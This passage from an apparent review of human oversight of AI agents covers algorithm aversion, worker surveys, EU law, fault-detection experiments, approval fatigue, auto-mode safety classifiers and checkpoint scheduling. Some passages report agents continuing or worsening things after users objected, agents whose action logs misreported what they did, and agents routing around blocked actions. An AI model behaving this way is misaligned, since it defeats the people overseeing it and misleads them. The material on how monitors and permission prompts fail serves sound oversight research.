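This supports Lee and Moray, although the timing of the questions weakens the evidence. Students rated their trust and self-confidence after the round they had chosen, because Patton did not want the questions to influence the choice. By then, those who refused the alert had just completed a round without it, which could have raised their confidence. Others may have adjusted their ratings to fit what they had done. The alert also did much less than an agent does, since the student still had to send off the truck.

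Surprisingly, students hardly changed their use of the alert when the task was harder. They sent off 63% of trucks on time in the easy version and 57% in the difficult one, but their self-confidence was almost the same (6.55 and 6.33 out of 10). People seem to decide whether to use automation based on how well they think they are doing. Patton cites an earlier study by Riley in which participants' confidence predicted their use of automation but their actual skill did not. In her later experiments, students watched for hostile ships, and their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Perceived workload also affected their use, so difficulty may matter once people notice it.

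If this carries over to agents, people who take over a task will not always be better at it than the agent. For example, a confident traveller who misreads fare conditions may take over a booking from an agent that reads them correctly.

Students who had first done the task by hand were more likely to choose the alert later than those who had started with it. The two groups had nearly the same gap between self-confidence and trust, so that gap can't explain the difference. Patton suggests the students who started by hand could see more clearly how much the alert helped. Patton also cites a 2019 study by Wiczorek and Meyer in which people who trusted the automation less than themselves still did not do everything by hand.

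A 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray with the simulated pasteurisation plant suggested that trust in a machine is based first on faith, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. An online atlas of replications lists this as a failed replication in its entry for FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*. The failure concerns how trust develops, so it doesn't count against the comparison of trust with self-confidence, but it is a reason to be cautious about drawing broad conclusions from small studies of one simulated plant.

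Some evidence suggests that people compare the machine with themselves each time it succeeds or fails. Yang and colleagues had 75 people identify pictures they had seen before. On each of 40 trials, the participant chose a picture, received a recommendation from an automated aid, made a final choice and then rated the aid. A wrong recommendation lowered trust more than a correct one raised it. Trust fell further when the final answer was also wrong, and slightly further when the participant's first choice had been right, although this last effect was marginal. A correct recommendation raised trust more when the participant's first choice had been wrong.

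By this logic, the woman would lose more trust in an agent that got the weekend wrong than in one that chose a poor fare from a confusing pricing scheme, because she knows which weekend she meant. But Yang and colleagues measured trust rather than takeovers, so their results don't show whether she would also be more likely to take over.

### When a small change is enough

People who can't take over part of a task may refuse the automation altogether. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested whether people are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm once they know it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do.

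In the first study, 288 people estimated the percentile ranks of 20 real high school students on a mathematics test. They could earn up to $5 for accuracy. Before starting, three of the four groups chose whether to rely on their own estimates or a statistical model's. They knew that the model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

In one experiment, 32% of participants chose to use a model when they could not change its estimates. The share rose to 76% when they could adjust every estimate by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could change half of the estimates by any amount. The groups that could make changes were also more accurate and earned more, because more of their members used the model.

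The second study, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much they could change.

| Largest change allowed, in percentiles | Share choosing the model | Average change by those who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 | 68% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 71% | 2.61 |
| 10 | 71% | 5.00 |

Letting participants change the model's estimates by two percentiles had almost the same effect as letting them change the estimates by ten. The model's typical error was 17.5 percentiles, so participants given the smaller limit are very unlikely to have wanted the option mainly to fix its mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily more of it, though they can't rule out a slight preference for larger changes.

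In a third study, people who had been able to adjust the model's estimates were more satisfied with the process, thought better of the model, and were more likely to choose it again after learning how they had done.

The result suggests that a person who seems to want the whole task back might be content with making one decision. The woman might let the agent book everything if she could choose the seat. But changing an estimate of a test score affects nothing else, while a small edit during an agent's run can affect every later step. Moving the departure by a day, for example, may make the hotel booking useless. Participants also made their choice before the work began in the first two studies and between two rounds in the third, so none chose partway through a round. Nobody has shown that one decision would be enough for a person who has just watched an agent pay for the wrong weekend.

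People do not always start out averse to algorithms. Earlier work by Dietvorst and colleagues found that most participants chose the algorithm if they had no information about its performance, but turned away from it after seeing it make mistakes. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) goes further and argues that people prefer algorithmic to human judgment, noting how widely they already rely on software for advice, such as which film to watch or which clothes to buy. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how many people want to do the task themselves, depending on whether participants are new to the agent or have seen it fail.

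### What workers want before they delegate

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 US workers from January to May 2025 about tasks from their own jobs. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks in 104 occupations. After a short spoken interview about their work, workers rated only the tasks they knew.

Workers rated, on a five-point scale, how much they wanted an AI system to do a task for them if it could do so completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of all tasks, but for only 17.1% of those in arts, design and media. Workers were less keen to hand over tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22).

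A second question used what Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | Definition | For the weekend trip |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own | She receives the itinerary |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to do its best | She confirms the dates |
| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either alone | She compares options with the agent and they settle the plan together |
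| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | It can't finish until she has chosen the flight and hotel |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | She guides every search |

H3 was the most common answer in 47 of the 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks on the same scale, with at least two experts per task. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts on 47.5% of tasks, the two groups agreed on 26.9%, and the experts chose a higher level on the remaining quarter. The experts rated travel agents' tasks mostly at H1, meaning that AI could already handle them alone.

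The question asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", though Shao and colleagues describe the answers as the level of involvement workers desire. A worker who thinks AI makes too many mistakes would choose a high level even if she wanted to be rid of the task. Someone who enjoys writing reports but thinks AI could write them unaided would choose a low one. The answers are therefore closer to a judgement about what AI can do than to a wish to take part, and the first question better measures what workers want.

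Each task also had few ratings. Participants gave 7,016 ratings before the researchers dropped occupations with too few people, an average of at most about eight per task. Each task was assigned the level that most raters chose, so one or two people could change it. This makes the overall pattern more reliable than the result for any particular task.

Even a perfect measure of what workers want beforehand would not predict when they step in. A worker who wants an equal partnership may mean a discussion at the start, approval at every step or a thorough edit at the end, and she would give the same rating on the scale in each case. She also answers with the usual course of the task in mind, whereas during a run she reacts to a particular mistake, perhaps with a deadline in an hour. In Lee's terms, a survey answer probably resembles the personal bias, which stays fairly stable, while trust and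 self-confidence change from one trial to the next. Stated preferences and behavior diverged widely in Yan's study, where participants asked to be consulted about most kinds of action and then approved two thirds of the excessive ones.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that fears about job security or surveillance could have kept workers from answering candidly. An employee who worries about losing her job has a good reason to say that it needs a human, but the same worry might not make her interrupt an agent that is filling in her expenses.

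### Leaving the machine for a person

Unlike someone taking over a task, a customer who asks a company's chatbot for a human being wants someone else to do the work. She usually wants a person who can make an exception, accept responsibility or understand why the matter is urgent. If her own AI agent is dealing with a hotel, she may also want to speak to the hotel's staff herself because she doesn't want software to represent her.

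A customer may ask for a human because she expects the chatbot to fail, not because she dislikes machines. In an invented example, a chatbot takes three minutes and solves the problem with probability *b*, while a clerk takes 12 minutes, including the wait, and always solves it. Trying the chatbot first takes 3 + (1 − *b*) × 12 minutes on average, which is less than 12 only if *b* is above 25%. For a question about check-in times, the chatbot is the obvious choice. For a refund that the rules don't allow, *b* may be close to zero, and even someone comfortable with chatbots would save time by asking for a clerk at once. A count of transfer requests therefore can't distinguish a preference for people from a low opinion of one particular chatbot.

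Telling people that they are talking to a machine can by itself greatly change how they respond. In a field experiment published in 2019 by Xueming Luo and colleagues, more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves as machines sold as much as proficient workers. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by about 80%. Customers judged this chatbot to be less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although it followed the same script.

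This is strong evidence that the label matters, because the calls were otherwise alike and real sales were at stake. It is weaker evidence that the customers wanted a human, since they had not asked for the call and could turn down a machine's offer without wanting to talk to a person. Someone whose flight has been cancelled can't just hang up, so she might accept a machine or insist far more on a human. The experiment also predates chatbots built on large language models, which many people now use every day.

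Some companies act as if customers prefer advice from people. Logg and colleagues note that firms selling algorithmic advice often go to great lengths to present it as purely human, citing the clothing service Stitch Fix as an example. This shows what companies believe about their customers, but they may be wrong.

The workers surveyed by Shao and colleagues also associated human involvement with dealing with people, as the tasks they placed at H5 stood out for the amount of interpersonal communication they required. But only 28% of participants expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI in their work, and 16.3% of those (less than 5% of all participants) mentioned its lack of human qualities. Doubts about AI's accuracy or reliability were almost three times as common. The participants were people who provide a service, and their customers might have answered differently.

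People may want a human partly because they want influence over the outcome. In a supplementary study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them, so the wish for a say wasn't limited to machines. A customer can argue with a clerk, whereas many chatbots can only repeat the rules. An experiment could separate the wish for a human from the wish for influence by varying who answers and whether they can grant refunds. If most customers still ask for a clerk who can't grant a refund when the chatbot can, they want a human being more than the refund.

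The person someone wants to reach may be a professor or a friend rather than a company's employee. The students who used OpenClaw wanted to see the email to their professor before it went out. A few might have preferred to write it themselves, but the study did not offer them that choice. The woman may be happy for an agent to negotiate with an airline and still want to tell her friend herself that the weekend has moved. That wish has little to do with confidence that she can write a better message, so the comparison of trust and self-confidence probably doesn't apply here.

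### What the law gives people

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This is narrower than a right to a human being, which is how the article is often described. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement.

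A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must provide suitable safeguards.

"Intervention" here means that someone on the company's side gets involved. It doesn't give a customer the right to do any of the process herself. The right to intervention applies only to significant decisions, so the woman isn't entitled to a human when a hotel's chatbot misunderstands her dates. If her own agent picks the wrong Friday, Article 22 offers her little help, because no company has made a decision about her.

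A newer EU law, Directive 2023/2673, comes closer to a right to leave a chatbot for a human. It covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans and insurance bought online, but not flights or hotels. Member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice, the consumer can request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract, and in justified cases afterwards. Unlike Article 22, the directive doesn't require an automated decision with serious consequences.

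Neither rule is evidence of how often people want a human. Legislators may grant a right because a few people need it badly, even if most never use it. The number of requests made under the two rules would also be a poor measure, since a customer has to know about the right and expect the effort to be worthwhile. Article 22 also protects people who aren't stepping back into a task because they never delegated one, such as an applicant turned down by a bank's software.

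## Do people step in when it matters?

To find out whether people step in when it matters, researchers need a record of when people needed to step in, separate from the record of when they wanted to question an agent, stop it, undo its work or take over. For the woman booking a weekend trip, even a perfect record of her wishes would be blank at step 4, because she hasn't seen the wrong date.

Many organisations count on people to catch an agent's mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

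### Needed and actual re-entry

Suppose the woman uses an agent for 200 tasks, and 40 of the runs contain a fault she should correct. The numbers here are invented.

| | The run needed her | The run did not need her |
|---|---|---|
| She stepped in | 24 (hits) | 16 (false alarms) |
| She did not step in | 16 (misses) | 144 (rightly left alone) |

Her hit rate is 60% (24 of 40), and her false-alarm rate is 10% (16 of 160). She stepped in 40 times and 40 runs needed her, so her supervision would look perfect from the totals alone, even though she missed 16 faults.

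Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to this problem. The theory separates how well people can tell faulty work from good work from how readily they act on a suspicion. A common measure of the first is

*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. Hers is about 1.5. A more anxious person with the same *d′* might step in on 80% of the faulty runs, but would also disturb 24% of the good ones. An interface that merely makes people nervous can therefore raise the hit rate without helping them recognise faults.

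False alarms can cause harm as well as waste time. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and point out that overseers can introduce errors of their own.

People must step in soon enough, and the agent must respond properly when they do. Wang and colleagues count 54 incidents in which more autonomous agents left people too little time to intervene, or none, because a consequential action had already begun or finished. A failure to step in can therefore be the system's fault. They also found 42 unsuccessful attempts to regain control. In 25 of these, the user's objection reached a less autonomous agent, but the agent carried on or made things worse.

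### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's work to see whether people would find them. They first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised it only later. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. A long exchange with an agent didn't necessarily show that someone was checking carefully, because it could consist mostly of "yes", "no" and requests to fix whatever hadn't worked.

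In the experiment, 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python programming did six short tasks in two rounds of three. The agent wrote a function, and participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent about it. The finished code also had to pass automatic tests, which the researchers warned covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a hidden fault that the tests missed in another, and visibly failed the tests in the third, where a comment also exposed the problem.

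One task was to add up members' charges, and the silent fault was that the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The rate ranged from one in 12 for a fault in merging timetable slots to nine in 12 for the refund fault, so the average depends heavily on which faults the researchers chose. Dissanayake and colleagues say people readily identified the visible failures, but give no rate. They also don't report how often people needlessly changed correct code, so we can't tell whether the participants who fixed more faults were better at recognising them or just more suspicious of everything.

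### Checking without finding the fault

The researchers traced what each participant did in the tasks with a silent fault.

| What happened | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required tests alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks | 23 |
| Checked a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but did not fix it | 4 |
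| Recognised and fixed the fault after a relevant check | 26 |
| Fixed it another way, such as by reading the code | 2 |

People who made generic checks reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Those who checked the wrong risk had thought about what could go wrong, but their checks couldn't expose the fault. In the task with the charges, a test with a cancelled payment would be relevant but wouldn't test refunds. In five other tasks, the evidence was on the screen, but the participant didn't realize what it meant.

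In 37 of the 43 tasks where the fault remained, the participant had done more than the required tests. Someone who only counted checks would classify most of these failures as active supervision. They would also miss the improvement between the rounds. Participants made extra checks in 92% of the tasks in the first round and 91% in the second, while the share of faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks became more relevant, and they interpreted the results better.

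Activity counts therefore can't measure how effective oversight is. Time spent on the agent's tab is no better, as the Sidecar study showed. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of ten developers, points out that people may also read without touching anything.

The categories in the table are less certain than the number of faults fixed, because one researcher classified the participants' messages and test code by hand. A second researcher classified 24% of them and agreed 75% of the time. The laboratory setting may partly explain the improvement in the second round. Participants saw their results after the first round, and one began to suspect "a trap in the questions". Faults were also unusually common, as in Yan's experiment. Four of the six tasks contained one.

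### Who catches silent faults?

Participants' confidence was not a reliable sign that they had fixed the fault. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the fault in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent fault and left the other rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the fault may have made them feel more thorough.

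Tasks in which people fixed the fault took an average of 10.8 minutes, against 5.8 for the others. Some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. People also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they fixed the fault (62% against 43%). They may have been reading and thinking, or waiting for the agent to answer more questions. In either case, measuring attention by the share of time spent typing would wrongly have made people seem less attentive in the tasks where they fixed the fault.

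Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures, but these sensors added little. At first, successful tasks seemed to involve fewer fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) per minute, but among the 16 people who fixed only one of the two faults, the difference was in the opposite direction. The watch measures didn't reliably distinguish success from failure, and the pulse readings from the glasses were too noisy to use.

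Programming skill mattered more. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. So although experienced users interrupted more often in the Claude Code logs, practice with the tool may not make people better at spotting its mistakes.

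A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came directly after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and overall, participants fixed silent faults at almost the same rate before and after a visible failure, so this is at most a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

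People miss errors in web tasks too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company ran several tasks at once with Magentic-UI, a web agent that shows its steps and lets people take over. Ten of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers later designed an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 people found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved, and they were more confident in the agent when they missed an error. People who accepted wrong answers often said the agent had followed a reasonable process.

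### Does it help to involve people from the start?

People might catch more mistakes if they helped to plan the task or approved each action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people recruited online and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than today's. The agent wrote a plan, then turned each step into an action in a simulated environment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, which could edit the plan, control the execution, do both or do neither. Those who controlled the execution could accept each action, give feedback on it or choose another.

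The table shows how often the final result was correct in three of the six tasks, and in all six together.

| Task | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting and changing an alarm | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. People who could edit the plan were able to split the step, though few succeeded. Those who controlled only the execution couldn't add the missing step, even if they noticed the problem. In the Japan trip task, the plan was good, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Control over the execution helped in this task, although more than three quarters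 of the results were still wrong.

In the alarm task, the plan was already correct, and people who could edit it often made it worse. Seeing buttons for changing the plan may have led them to assume that it needed changing. Across all six tasks, involving people had no reliable effect on how often the result was correct. It did increase their mental workload and lower their confidence, though lower confidence was reasonable because almost half of the results were wrong.

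Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the original plans were flawed and three were good. The published averages imply that people with no involvement distrusted 14% of the flawed plans and 13% of the good ones, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

That comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because a flawed plan could still work. For example, the agent completed a credit card task correctly 78% of the time despite an imperfect plan. But participants distrusted the plans for the two tasks that nearly always failed about as often (15% of the time) as the plans for the three that usually succeeded (13%). He and colleagues suggest that the plans looked trustworthy because they were clear and logically structured.

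### The out-of-the-loop problem

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that people who watch an automated industrial process lose the ability to step in, because automation leaves them with a job that only someone in active control can do well. Even highly motivated people can't stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, since people can record numbers without noticing what they are. Their skills also fade, and they need time to work out the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to do this, but someone who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

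In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied the effect in a navigation task that people did with the help of an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions. The amount of control people had kept strongly affected how much of their understanding they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was the shift from actively working out what was happening to passively receiving information.

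This fits the coding experiment only in part. Participants were busy and worked for minutes at a time, so they can't have missed the faults because of long, uneventful watching. But they were judging code they hadn't written, so they may have lacked the understanding that comes from solving a problem oneself. Keeping people partly involved doesn't reliably help either. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the few systematic studies of how much to automate as having "somewhat mixed results", and the results from He and colleagues were also mixed.

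### Is it reasonable to check less?

One participant in the coding experiment said the tasks felt low-stakes and didn't justify more effort. This is a fair objection to the study, because people might check more carefully if their own customers were waiting for refunds. Checking everything would also remove most of the benefit of having an agent.

Checking also becomes less worthwhile as agents improve. Suppose the woman keeps her hit rate of 60% and her false-alarm rate of 10%, but only four of 200 runs contain a fault, down from 40. She would step in about 22 times, about 20 of them needlessly. If a false alarm can spoil good work, as in the alarm task, she might do better to leave the agent alone when little is at stake.

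However, low stakes don't explain why participants were mostly confident about faulty code, since someone who knowingly skips a check has reason to be unsure of the result. Some of those interviewed beforehand also hadn't noticed that they were checking less. People need to know roughly what they are leaving unchecked if they are to delegate sensibly.

Earning trust is also harder for an agent than it seems, because its record includes only the faults that someone noticed. Suppose the woman has checked 30 runs and found nothing wrong. If she notices every fault, she can be 95% confident that the agent goes wrong in no more than about 10% of runs. If she notices only 39% of faults, that limit rises to about 24%. The record may be least reliable for the worst faults, since the users Mittal and colleagues surveyed expected serious failures to be harder to notice.

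Even a reliable accuracy figure isn't enough to determine how much checking an agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes occasionally planting known errors in an agent's work so that people can find out how much they miss. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the machine. A few planted errors might reduce trust less if the user is told about them straight afterwards, since the user would know that the agent had not made them.

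## When should the agent itself call the person in?

People often check too little or look in the wrong place, so an agent might help by choosing when to stop and ask. The woman booking a weekend trip could then cook dinner and look at the screen only when her phone buzzed. But if the agent asks before each of its twelve steps, she might as well make the booking herself. By the ninth question she may be tapping "yes" without reading it, which is known as approval fatigue.

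### What does a 97% approval rate show?

In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, and Anthropic cited it when it made auto mode the default for new sessions on several subscription plans. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions in place of the user.

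Anthropic may be right that many users approve by reflex, but the 97% approval rate it cites as a sign of this isn't enough to show it. If 3% of prompts concern a bad action, a perfectly attentive user approves 97% of them. A user who reads nothing and refuses 3% at random has the same approval rate but lets nearly every bad action through. To tell these users apart, we would need to know which prompts deserved a refusal. A high rate doesn't prove trust either, because repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, as *Let the Agent Do It?* points out.

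Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents to them. Anthropic reads this as closer scrutiny, but the rate could also be high because a plan contains many decisions. If a plan contained 16 decisions and users objected to each one independently 3% of the time, they would reject about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶) without examining any single decision more closely. Users may also reject a plan just to add a detail.

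Better evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone.

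Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue, but a long run of prompts can't be the main reason testers approved dangerous commands, since they approved about five in six even early on. The testers had little to lose and were working on code that wasn't theirs. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized how many prompts came before the dangerous command, so testers who clicked quickly may be overrepresented among those who saw it late.

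The comparison with the classifier is also incomplete, because Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands its classifier blocks. A classifier that blocked everything would catch 100% of dangerous commands. The experiment is good evidence that people miss dangerous commands, but it doesn't show how much useful work auto mode prevents.

Even a few well-chosen prompts may not be enough for people to catch an agent's excessive actions. In Yan's experiment, people who saw only the ten prompts selected by a language model still let 46% of the excessive actions through.

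### How people get rid of prompts

Many users find ways to stop permission prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks*, 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Some of these rules, such as one that allows any Python program, permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all prompts bypassed.

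*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports about agents and files, and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the approval prompt was uninformative (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Users would find such a prompt just as hard to judge if the agent asked less often.

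*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce the burden. One is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage. Anthropic reports that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. Another is to have the user approve a whole plan at once. The paper also describes screening actions and asking the user only about the risky ones, which it says no product had adopted. Auto mode seems to fit that description fairly well.

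Permissions can also be lasting but narrow, which removes many prompts while still limiting what the agent can do alone. With the system in *Options, Not Clicks*, a user can let an agent send email without asking, but only to addresses at one company. Participants granted such limited permissions 46.3% of the time, 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary system they tried for comparison.

Auto mode calls the user in fairly late. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary prompts come back. Users often want the agent to look for another way, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that this can feel like overreach if the user objected to the purpose of the action. For example, if the woman refuses to let the agent email her friend because she wants to break the news herself,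 she won't want it to send a text message instead.

### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou and colleagues studied checkpoints instead of permission prompts.

In an initial study, eight people were observed using three commercial or public agents for five tasks, including booking travel, filling a shopping cart and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the final result of the others. The agent's list of actions often didn't match what it had done. In one run, the agent listed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

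Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Nobody wanted a return to full supervision either, and one said that rather than check every step, they would do the task themselves. Across the five tasks, people usually followed the same sequence:

1. Confirm: compare the result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnose: if it was wrong, go through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
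3. Correct: tell the agent how to fix it.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats that step and the ones after it.

There were exceptions. Two experienced players went straight to the crucial moments in Overcooked, and in two runs people repaired a spreadsheet by hand because the errors were small. In five of the 40 runs, participants missed an error.

Zhou and colleagues use the sequence to calculate how often an agent should stop, looking for the schedule with the lowest expected time. An early check takes time even when nothing is wrong, but a late one means searching through more steps and repeating more work if there is an error.

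Suppose that the person has confirmed everything up to step *i*, and the next checkpoint comes after step *j*. Let *C* be the time needed to confirm, *D* the time to inspect one step while looking for the mistake, *K* the time to correct it and *R* the time to redo one step. If these times are the same throughout the task, the expected time to the end is

*T*(*i*, *j*) = *C* + *P*(*i*, *j*) *V*(*j*) + Σ *F*(*m*) [(*m* − *i*)*D* + *K* + (*j* − *m* + 1)*R* + *V*(*m* − 1)],

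where the sum runs over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that all these steps are right, and *F*(*m*) is the probability that the first mistake is at step *m*. *V*(*j*) is the expected time from step *j* onward with the best possible schedule, and it is zero after the last step. The person always pays for the confirmation. If the work is right, only the time after *j* remains. If it is wrong, the person inspects the steps up to the first mistake, corrects it, waits for the agent to repeat the work, and continues from the last good step.

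An algorithm solves this from the last step back to the first. The correction time *K* doesn't affect the schedule, because someone has to correct every mistake no matter when the checks happen. The formula also leaves out the agent's first attempt at each step, which takes the same time under any schedule.

### A task with two steps

Suppose the agent has only to choose the date and then a flight, and gets each right 80% of the time. Confirming and inspecting a step cost one unit each, and so does redoing a step. With correction left out, the expected time *v* for one remaining step satisfies

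*v* = 1 + 0.2(1 + 1 + *v*),

which gives *v* = 1.75. The woman always confirms once, and one time in five she also inspects the step, waits for the agent to redo it and starts again. If she checks after each step, she does this twice, so the whole task costs 3.5 units.

If she checks only at the end, two things can go wrong. The date is wrong 20% of the time, in which case she inspects one step and the agent redoes both. The date is right but the flight is wrong 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2), in which case she inspects two steps and the agent redoes one. Her expected time *w* therefore satisfies

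*w* = 1 + 0.2(1 + 2 + *w*) + 0.16(2 + 1 + 1.75),

which gives *w* = 2.95. When repeating work is cheap, she should wait until the end. The order flips when repeating a step costs five units instead of one.

| Cost of redoing one step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.95 | 3.50 |
| 3.2 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 5 | 5.95 | 5.50 |

These numbers assume that she keeps the same schedule after a mistake. The full model lets her switch to a better one.

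The schedule also depends heavily on how reliable the agent is. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues found that the best schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets at most 70% of steps right. At 99%, one check at the end is enough. When they made four steps in the middle less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there.

Better agents should therefore need fewer checkpoints on tasks of this length, but people may also give them longer tasks. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about a 37% chance of finishing 100 steps without a mistake, which is roughly the same as the chance that an agent that gets 90% right will finish ten steps without one.

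### Testing the checkpoints

Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community, using simulated agents that edited images, filled shopping carts and played Overcooked in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. In each domain, every participant supervised one run with checks along the way and one with a single check at the end.

The runs with intermediate checks took 229 seconds on average, compared with 265 for the others, a reduction of 13.54%. Time fell by 17% in shopping, 16% in Overcooked and 7% in image editing. People confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there was less to look at. They also spent less time diagnosing problems and redoing work. 81% preferred the intermediate checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks were disruptive.

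Intermediate checks helped almost only when the agent made a mistake early. They cut the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. For the woman, a check after step 4 would stop the agent from booking a flight and a room for the wrong weekend, but a series of checks is mostly a nuisance if the only mistake is a misspelled name in the last email.

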